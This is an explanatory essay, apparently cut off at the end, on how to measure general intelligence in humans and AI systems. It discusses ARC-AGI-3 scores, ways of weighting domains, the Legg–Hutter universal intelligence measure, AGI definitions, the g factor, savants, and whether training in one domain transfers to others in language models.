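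On ARC-AGI-3, a player scores well by finishing levels in few moves compared with people, so blind trial and error does badly. At launch, people could solve every game, and the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test setup, and used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% or 100%.

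The two setups differ in how much the model remembers. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, its earlier reasoning also carries over between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning. In the standard setup, no leading model had got past the first level. The standard setup is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since no human player forgets every thought that isn't written down.

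A tester can watch a system like this learn the rules of a game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that tries a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules. It writes the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out in files that it consults later. It doesn't adjust its neural network on the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in its notes and its current context. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra also wrote the rules of each game as short logical statements, in its own shorthand.

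### Practicing for the unexpected

A model can become familiar with a test even if the test's puzzles are new. ARC's private puzzles resemble its public ones, and a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, a "new" puzzle may be very close to one the model has practiced. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this has happened with both earlier versions of ARC, whether or not developers intended it. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids of plain numbers with no mention of ARC or colors, referred in its reasoning to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's color code.

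This shows that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but not how much of its score depended on it. Another result from Faisal's report casts more doubt on ARC-AGI-2 as a measure of general intelligence. A model with only 76 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard after training from scratch, well above the previous year's winning score. Such a small model probably could not hold a conversation about Austria, let alone write a proof. ARC puzzles can apparently be a domain like any other, where a model can do well while being good at little else.

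ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because its games differ more and the player has to discover the goal. But developers have had its public games since March, so practice may explain part of the rise from below 1% to 100%. I would be surprised if practice explained the whole rise.

Practice on other games doesn't reveal the rules of a new one, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the new rules in fewer moves than most people needed.

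In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, accepts that the model builds explicit descriptions of how each game works. He calls the result impressive but denies that it proves general intelligence, because nobody knows how robust the ability is. He expects it to work best where a computer can check the answer and to run into trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Success on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that a model can learn small, self-contained games on the spot, but much weaker evidence that it can run a business.

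### Getting easy questions right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* tests robustness with questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family require the same ability at about the same difficulty, but differ in details such as names, order or layout. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, and kept a family only if at least three out of four people could answer its original question.

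Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of single tries that succeed. The stricter score is the chance that all 16 tries succeed when a model tries each of the four questions in a family four times. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, its single-try score on that question is 83%, but only a third of the possible sets of four tries contain no mistake.

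| Model | Single try | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one of the four. This was true of 61% to 85% of such families, depending on the model, and the model got the other three questions right on all six tries. A model that lacked the ability should fail the whole family. The models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and the other three versions caused very few errors.

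The questions were new, so the models had no published answers to memorize, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. These results don't show that the models only recite. In 8% of wrong answers, the model showed clearer signs of recall by solving a well-known puzzle without noticing that a detail had changed, or by accepting a false premise. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that odd mistakes like these don't by themselves show that a system lacks general intelligence, because an unfamiliar kind of mind will have unfamiliar weak points. By the same reasoning, they would not infer broad ability from an excellent score on one kind of test.

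### People recite too

People in the same study also made mistakes. They answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after Kelly and colleagues had removed the ones people found hardest. One discarded question asked about an event that never happened, and three out of four people named a real treaty, choosing the familiar answer as the models did.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and language models share mechanisms of this kind in everyday reasoning. One of its questions is where Chicago is if Ali is facing it and then turns right (the answer is on Ali's left). To find out whether people's errors were just lapses of attention, the researchers gave 70 people a second try at the questions they had missed. Their first and second answers were moderately consistent, so at least some of the errors were not random.

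Most people rely on familiar patterns most days, so a machine's reliance on them doesn't show that it can't reason. The tests are still useful, because a person who gets Ali's question wrong can usually draw a sketch and correct the answer, while the contestant with a list of clues has no other method to try.

A single calculation can also mix recall and reasoning. Someone who multiplies 17 by 23 on paper follows a method but remembers that 7 times 3 is 21. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), researchers edited a language model to remove parts of its network associated with memorized material. Its score on one set of mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions barely changed. On one school problem, the edited model wrote exactly the same reasoning as before and got only the arithmetic wrong. The researchers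 could not tell whether the model had memorized its arithmetic or the edit had damaged specialized parts of the network that it used for exact calculation.

A tester therefore learns more by measuring how quickly accuracy falls as questions move further from what the contestant has practiced. One contestant might get 100% on old clues, 98% on reworded ones, 95% on combined facts and 90% under an invented law of succession. Another might get 100%, 70%, 20% and 5% on the same four sets. Both use some stored knowledge and some reasoning, but only the first could answer most questions about an Austria with a different law of succession from the real one.

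## How does a one-domain expert score on measures of general intelligence?

Suppose a tester has a reliable score for the contestant in each of ten domains. Getting a single number for general intelligence requires combining the ten scores, and the result depends heavily on how the tester combines them.

Each score here is the share of adults whom the performer beats, so 0.5 is ordinary and 1 is better than everyone. The contestant scores 1 in Austrian history and 0.5 in the other nine domains. An all-rounder scores 0.6 in all ten. The contestant's mean is (9 × 0.5 + 1) / 10, or 0.55. The contestant's geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is about 0.54, and the minimum is 0.5. The all-rounder scores higher on all three measures, with 0.6 on each.

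### Weights and scales

The contestant can overtake the all-rounder without answering another question. If history has weight *w* and the other nine domains share the rest, the contestant's weighted mean is

0.5(1 − *w*) + *w* = 0.5 + 0.5*w*

which is above 0.6 whenever *w* is above 20%. Insisting on equal weights doesn't settle the matter, because the tester also decides what counts as a domain. Splitting Austrian history into medieval, early modern and modern periods makes twelve domains, and the contestant's mean rises to 7.5 / 12, or 0.625.

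The result also depends on the scale. If a score is the share of adults beaten, it can't exceed 1, so the contestant's history score stops there however far ahead the contestant is. A tester might prefer an open-ended scale, on which an ordinary adult still scores 0.5 and the best human expert scores 1, but someone twice as good as that expert scores 2. With ten equal weights, the contestant's mean then exceeds the all-rounder's when the history score is above 1.5.

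| Way of combining | Contestant | All-rounder | Weight on history needed to overtake | History score needed to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.60 | over 20% | over 1.5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.54 | 0.60 | over 26% | over 3.1 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.53 | 0.60 | over 33% | impossible |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.60 | impossible | impossible |

The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and low scores lower it more than they do the other two means. The contestant's harmonic mean would be 0.56 even if the history score were infinite.

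The ordinary mean suits cases where strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, as in a quiz where every clue earns the same money. The minimum suits a job like flying a plane alone, where superb navigation can't make up for being unable to land. The mean is a poor measure of general intelligence when scores have no upper limit. A pocket calculator that multiplies a million times as fast as the best human could score 1,000,000 in arithmetic and 0 in the other nine domains, for a mean of 100,000.

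### Every environment a program can produce

Someone has to choose which domains go on a list of ten. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid this choice by including every environment that a computer program can describe. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and express each part of that definition mathematically.

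An agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward after each action. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this pattern. In one example, somebody tosses two coins, and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess.

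Legg and Hutter limit the total reward from each environment to at most 1, and write *V* for the total that the agent can expect. The agent's score is

Υ = Σ 2⁻ᴷ *V*

The sum covers all the environments, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given environment. Chollet uses the same measure of information.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. If there were only three environments, with *K* equal to 3, 5 and 10, their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A generalist whose expected rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 would score about 0.078. A specialist that gets nothing from the two simpler environments and a perfect 1 from the most complex would score about 0.001, roughly 1/80 of the generalist's score.

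The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the best explanation is the simplest one that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Weighting simple environments more heavily favors agents that try simple explanations first. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights.

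Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue as their example of a specialist. It would earn a very high reward in the chess environment, but that environment counts for little in their measure because it is fairly complex, and Deep Blue would do badly in almost every other environment. They rank it below an extremely crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten, this learner repeats whatever has brought the most reward, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it would pick up some patterns in many simple environments. They also point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

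The quiz contestant's perfect category counts for even less than chess. The rules of chess fit on a page, but the 1.2 gigabytes of facts about Austria would be hard to compress, so the shortest program for the quiz would probably be at least a billion bits long. The quiz's weight would then be at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and a perfect record would add practically nothing to the contestant's score. But a human contestant, unlike Deep Blue, can learn as well as anyone else, so their total score is about the same as an ordinary person's. Legg and Hutter don't know how high that is. They suspect that some learning algorithms might score higher, because much of the human brain is specialized for handling information from human senses.

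A specialist can be useful despite a low score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares Google's self-driving system with AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of roads. Google's system has that knowledge built in, but would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

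Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute *K* in every case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore looked for a practical way to estimate the score. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still treat AIXI as the theoretical endpoint of their continuum of machine intelligence.

### Choosing a programming language

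A program's length depends on the language it is written in (technically, on the "reference machine" that runs it). Legg and Hutter considered this a minor issue. A translator from one language to another has a fixed length, so switching languages changes *K* by no more than that length, which is small for reasonable languages.

But *K* is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 100 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Suppose in some language the one-digit program "0" produces the game of chess, and every other program begins with "1". Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together have at most 1/2. If only wins earn a reward, a machine that always won at chess would score at least 1/2, while an agent that never won at chess could score at most 1/2, however good it was at everything else.

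Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved much more generally that any policy a program could follow, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. For a given policy, they construct an environment that gives high rewards until the agent first deviates from the policy, and none afterwards. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. Other machines bring AIXI's score close to the minimum.

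*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the choice of language matters less for programs that only predict what comes next, because a bad choice causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent that has to act may never recover from a bad choice. If it starts out believing that any change of policy will be disastrous, it may never try the action that would prove it wrong.

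Leike and Hutter admit that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has satisfactorily defined a natural one. One could require a short translator to some standard language, but would then have to decide which language should be the standard. The Legg–Hutter score therefore can't reliably rank two agents that are at all close.

The contestant's case depends less on the choice of language. A language would give the Austrian quiz a large weight only if it had the facts of Austrian history built in, and a translator from any ordinary language would have to contain roughly a billion bits of those facts. Chess is so much simpler that designing a language to give it a large weight would be far easier.

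### A grid and a ten-part test

Researchers who want to classify real systems use much shorter lists. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that classifies AI systems by performance and generality. A machine with the contestant's profile is "Superhuman Narrow AI" for Austrian history. If it can also learn new skills as well as an ordinary adult, it belongs in a second cell, for general systems at the 50th-percentile level, which they call "Competent".

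The all-rounder, at the 60th percentile in everything, is in the same "Competent" cell as the contestant, since the next level starts at the 90th. The difference between 0.5 and 0.6, which decided the earlier comparison, has no effect here. The two are equally general on this grid, though only the contestant also has a superhuman ability.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, kept a numerical score instead. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on human test scores. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and each of these into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues selected ten broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total, so that 100%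 means AGI. They gave these scores to two OpenAI models, both now well out of date:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
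| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

History accounts for 2 of the 10 points for general knowledge. One sample question, about the goals of the Congress of Vienna in 1815, is in the contestant's category, but European history is only one of four history topics, alongside American, world and art history. If the four count equally, knowing everything about Austria could add at most half a point out of 100. The standard is what well-educated adults commonly know, so knowing more adds nothing. The contestant would therefore score about the same as any other ordinary adult. A chess program would score close to zero, since playing chess is not one of the tasks.

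*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) regards the fixed list of ten abilities as a strength. Hendrycks and colleagues took the list from an existing theory, so nobody can redefine AGI around whatever a particular system does well. The paper adds that their definition requires coverage of many domains, but not the transfer of skills to new conditions.

A system can get a high total despite a serious gap. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing long-term memories. Its speed adds 9 points to the total, but Reynolds doubts that a system is generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new between sessions. Both OpenAI models also scored 0% on storing long-term memories.

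The total hides the gap because Hendrycks and colleagues combine the ten scores with an ordinary mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes. A geometric mean would overcorrect. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for memory storage, so both would get a total of 0, despite GPT-5's large gains in mathematics and reasoning.

These problems affect the percentages more than the label "AGI". As long as every ability has some weight, a weighted mean can reach 100% only if all ten scores do, so a specialist can't qualify as AGI through extra skill in one domain. Someone who gave mathematics half the weight and speed almost none would calculate a very different total for GPT-5, but would agree about which systems had reached 100%.

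### Beating every mix of people

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) compares AI with teams as well as individuals. Its economic model of companies gives every person or AI a score for each skill and another for coordination, the ability to work well with others. In the main example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores 1 for coding and 9 for writing. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two skill scores, so either specialist alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 for each skill, so its competence is 5.

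Mixing people in every possible proportion produces a set of average profiles called a convex hull. Imas and colleagues call an AI "minimal AGI" if its profile lies inside this set, and superintelligent if no mix of people beats it in any domain. The possible mixes include teams made up entirely of coders or entirely of writers, so a superintelligence has to match the best specialists in every domain, including coordination.

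Leaving coordination aside, an AI that scores 4 for both skills is minimal AGI. Its competence of 4 is higher than that of any one person in the example, but the mixed team still outperforms it. A machine that scores 100 for coding and 1 for writing is neither superintelligent, because any writer is better at writing, nor minimal AGI, because no mix of people reaches 100 for coding. The quiz contestant also fits neither label, outperforming every mix of people in Austrian history but doing worse than many of them in everything else.

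On its own, the coding machine has a competence of 1.98, barely more than a human coder's. But if copies of it replaced the coders in the mixed team, the team would average 50.5 for coding and 5 for writing, and its competence would rise from 5 to about 9.1. A one-domain expert can therefore improve a team far more than you would expect from its individual score, provided that other members can do the work it can't.

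### Is any set of weights better than another?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone who lists all the types of task, weights them, tests a system on each and combines the results into a score. The formula might include a rule that serious incompetence at important tasks keeps the total low. If this model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they argue, there will always be another that is about equally plausible and gives a very different result, so every such score is arbitrary.

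Recognizing the objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex visual processing, but it is not obvious that this ability should count toward the same total as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out, however, would ignore a large part of what human minds do.

A one-domain expert's score can depend on how much weight a measure gives to physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues omit motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not the body. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), this removes six of the sixteen broad abilities in one standard version of the theory of intelligence they use. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the total to sensory and motor ability, and the other half to the average of four kinds of reasoning. A machine that reasoned perfectly but had no body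 could score 100% on the first scale but only 50% on the second. A robot with perfect sensory and motor ability that couldn't reason at all would also score 50% on the second scale.

Including every possible problem doesn't produce a neutral result either. Yampolskiy (2020) argued in *Human ≠ AGI* that an agent combining the abilities of that year's narrow systems would already outperform any person on average across all possible problems. Those problems include many that people never attempt, such as working out a password from the sound of typing. Yampolskiy also quotes Chollet on the No Free Lunch theorem. Under that theorem, any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average if every possible problem has the same weight, so a one-domain expert would score the same as everyone else on such a measure.

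Even if no single set of weights is correct, some rankings are the same under all of them. The contestant matches an average person in nine domains and beats that person in the tenth, history, so every weighted mean that gives history any weight puts the contestant ahead. The geometric mean does too, while the minimum gives a tie. Stretching the scale for history can't change the order, because the order depends only on who does better in each domain. A machine that beat the contestant in all ten domains would also rank higher under any of these rules.

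This kind of agreement needs some limit on which environments count. Leike and Hutter proved that if every environment a program can produce counts, no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in some. For any agent, they can construct an environment that rewards its choices and penalizes a rival's. For example, a quiz that gave a large prize for getting the date of Maria Theresa's death wrong would favor the average player over the contestant. Someone has to exclude such quizzes or give them very little weight, which takes judgment, but much less than choosing an exact weight for every domain.

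Many other comparisons give the same result under any sensible weights. With an arithmetic mean and scores capped at 1, the contestant beats the all-rounder only if Austrian history makes up more than a fifth of the total. A chess program that scores 1 for chess and 0 for everything else beats the all-rounder only if chess makes up more than three-fifths. Nobody trying to measure general intelligence would choose such weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric".

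The weights matter a great deal when comparing two uneven profiles with similar totals, though they would hardly matter if all abilities rose and fell together. Someone who scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.4 in the other seven has a mean of 0.55, the same as the contestant's. The contestant has the higher geometric mean, 0.54 to 0.51, but a little extra weight on the other person's three strong domains gives that person the higher weighted mean. For a pair like this, there may be no fact about who is more intelligent overall.

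## Does excellence in one domain predict ability in others?

People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than not to be above average at arithmetic and at fitting shapes together. This is why a contestant who never misses a clue about Austria seems clever in general. That inference is reasonable for most people, but may not be for this contestant or for a machine.

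### The *g* factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on very different ones. He proposed that a single quantity, *g*, for general intelligence, contributed to performance on all the tests.

Researchers often estimate *g* as the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, this sum typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. For example, if ten tests all had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, it would account for (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 55%. The *g* from one set of tests correlates above 0.95 with the *g* from another, and *g* strongly predicts educational attainment and job performance.

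Suppose all we know about Clara is that she is in the top 1 in 1,000 on one of those ten tests, which puts her about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. The best guess for her score on any of the other tests is 0.5 × 3.1, or about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, ahead of roughly 94% of people. So it makes sense to expect her to be good at other things. But if scores follow a bell curve, about one in 27 people with her first score would be below average on a second test.

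Many real correlations are lower than 0.5. Burgoyne and colleagues (2016) combined earlier studies of chess players and found a correlation of only about 0.24 between chess skill and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. At that correlation, a chess player in the top 1 in 1,000 would on average solve such problems better than about 77% of people. Correlations may also be weaker among the most able people. In 1927 Spearman reported an average correlation of about 0.47 among ordinary schoolchildren and 0.78 among children with intellectual disabilities.

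The existence of *g* doesn't show why the scores are correlated. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that correlations would appear even without a single general ability, if each test drew on a large sample of small abilities and the samples overlapped. Another theory is that abilities strengthen each other as they develop. For example, reading builds a child's vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes science lessons easier to follow. If either theory is right, *g* is a useful summary of a person's scores but not the cause of them, and a very high history score need not be a sign of a general ability that would show up in every other subject.

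### People who excel at one thing

The clearest human exceptions are savants. In 1965 the psychiatrist William Horwitz and colleagues described identical twins with tested IQs between 60 and 70 who could name the day of the week for dates centuries away, but had trouble with simple arithmetic. A person can do this by knowing the 14 possible calendars and which years use each one. There are only 14 because January 1 can fall on any of seven weekdays and a year may or may not have a leap day. The sequence of calendars repeats every 400 years, and this knowledge gives the right weekday for all 146,097 dates in the cycle.

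Kim Peek, on whom the film *Rain Man* was based, had a much wider range. Treffert and Christensen (2005) reported in *Inside the Mind of a Savant* that he knew about 9,000 books by heart and could also name the weekday for a given date. His overall IQ was 87, with some subtest scores in the superior range and others in the range of intellectual disability, and he had great difficulty with abstract ideas. Savants like Peek show that a person can have an extraordinary skill without high general ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also take such cases as a challenge to the assumption that high ability in one area tends to go with high ability in another. That goes a little too far, since savants are rare and a correlation of 0.5 allows many exceptions.

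Ordinary experts can be nearly as specialized. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave a master, a good amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at a position from a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board. The master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three placed only three or four correctly. The master's advantage came from recognizing familiar groups of pieces and remembering each group as a single item, not from a better memory for objects on a board in general. The study tested only one player at each level. Later work with more players found that masters remember random positions slightly better than weaker players, probably because even a random board contains a few familiar patterns.

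In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) followed a student as he trained his memory for digits. At first he could repeat about seven random digits after hearing them once, which is normal. After more than 230 hours of practice over a year and a half, he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner and turned groups of digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When the researchers switched from digits to letters, he could remember only about six. Someone who tested him only on digits could have wrongly concluded that he had one of the best memories in the world.

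### Does practice carry over?

The student's practice didn't help him with letters, and studies of larger groups have mostly found the same. Psychologists often find near transfer, to tasks much like the practiced one, but rarely find far transfer, to very different ones.

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that, on average, chess lessons seemed to raise children's scores in other subjects and on cognitive tests by about 0.34 standard deviations, music lessons by 0.16 and memory training by 0.12. But better studies found smaller effects, and the effects were close to zero when the comparison group also did something new and enjoyable. In a large English trial (Jerrim et al., 2016), children in 50 of 100 primary schools had about 30 hours of chess lessons. A year later, they were no better at mathematics than children in the other schools.

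Broad training improves general ability more than narrow training does. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, estimated that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by about one to five points. But school teaches many things, and the quiz contestant may have studied only Austria.

People's abilities in different domains are correlated, even though training in one does little for the others. This is probably in part because people who learn one thing quickly tend to learn other things quickly too, and because some people have better health and schooling than others. A high score is therefore evidence about the learner and the learner's circumstances, though weaker evidence if the learner needed thousands of hours to get it.

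### Do language models have a *g* factor?

Researchers have applied Spearman's method to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. The correlations are stronger than in humans. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, though its data supported up to three factors.

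The more recent *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed a public leaderboard from July 2026. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Zhu also held out each of four benchmarks that imitate professional work, one at a time, and predicted each model's score on it from the model's other scores. A simple average of those scores predicted 77% of the variation, and using three factors instead raised this to only 81%. So for models of this kind, good scores on some benchmarks are a very good sign of a good score on another.

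Much of the correlation between benchmark scores may be because newer models are better at everything. Among schoolchildren, shoe size is correlated with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Researchers can correct for this by comparing children of the same age, and they can correct for models' release dates similarly. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which had full results for 19 models on five benchmarks, the correction reduced the first component's share of the variation from 90% to 77%. Zhu's correction reduced the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, but there were too few models to rule out a true reduction of zero.

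Size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied 19 kinds of reasoning task and found that the dominant factor partly reflected how many adjustable numbers a model has. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, about the same as among human tests. These corrections leave a substantial common factor, but they don't reveal its cause. For instance, models of the same size and release date can still differ in the quality of their training data, which would affect many benchmarks.

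The number of models in these studies also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed more than 4,000 models from another leaderboard and pointed out that many were altered versions of a few base models, so their results are not fully independent. The results fitted well with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, which means a single score leaves out some of the differences between models.

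Even within mathematics, a good result on ordinary problems does not always predict a good result on difficult ones. *ELBench* (2026) tested InnoSpark-235B, a model specialized for education. The model scored 81% on a standard set of mathematics problems but only 13% to 20% on three years of a harder American contest, on which a strong general model can score above 90%.

### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

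The correlations compare finished models, which developers have usually trained on many subjects. To find out whether skill in one domain produces skill in another, researchers train a model further on one subject and test it on others.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a medium-sized model, Qwen3-14B-Base, using only mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries the problems itself and training makes whatever led to right answers more likely. They trained another to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

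| Test | Before training | After reinforcement | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Common sense (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

The two copies were almost equally good at mathematics, but reinforcement improved all the other scores while imitation made three of them much worse. A tester who saw only the mathematics scores couldn't have predicted this difference. Some of the larger gains, such as the one in planning, may come from the model learning to work through a problem and give a clear answer, which helps on almost any test.

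Two other studies found that training can help well outside its own subject. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on 5,000 mathematics problems, and its score on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. Training it instead on ordinary chat requests, with another model grading the replies, raised its mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did. Transfer was weaker in the other direction. On a test of open-ended conversation, the copy trained on mathematics scored 29.9%, while the copy trained on chat scored 61.2%. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles improved a model's mathematics, but its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly with training on those subjects themselves.

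Other results are less encouraging. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 published models with the versions their developers started from. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the subjects covered by the training and lowered it by 3.19 points in others. Results varied widely between models. One gained 30 points in its own subject and lost 23 elsewhere, while another gained about 25 points in both. Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a different area. Training on mathematics helped with programming, but neither mathematics nor programming helped with a group of tests covering law, finance and medicine.

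Whether training in one domain helps in others can even depend on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models from different families on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved and the other got worse.

Cheng and colleagues explain such results with a theory in which a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes the strategies that worked on the practice problems more common and pushes out the rest. Suppose that on some new type of problem, a model would choose strategy A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. If training rewards A and B and eventually eliminates C, the chance of choosing A rises to

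0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%

If the model always carries out its chosen strategy correctly, its success rate on the new problems doubles from 20% to 40% when only strategy A solves them, but falls from 50% to zero when only strategy C does. This calculation is idealized, but the researchers did find that training reduced the average number of different strategies the model used per question from 3.24 to 2.66 on 240 test questions.

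If this theory is right, skill should transfer between tasks that call for the same strategy, rather than between tasks in the same subject. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) tested this within mathematics in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*. They trained models on worked solutions that shared either the topic of the test problems, such as probability, or the method, such as counting the same thing in two ways. Sharing the method helped more in all 40 comparisons. Quiz categories are topics, so expertise in one gives little indication of which other skills come with it.

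### Systems built for one job

Before the extra training, all the models in these experiments had been trained on vast amounts of text on many subjects. When practice in mathematics improves a model's programming, it is probably helping the model use what it had already learned about code. AlphaZero's chess network started with random weights and trained only on chess, so it had learned nothing about code that better reasoning could draw on.

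The correlations have the same limitation, because they depend on which systems a researcher includes. Suppose four language models have the following invented scores:

| System | Chess | History |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 50 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 70 |
| Model 4 | 80 | 90 |
| Chess program | 100 | 0 |

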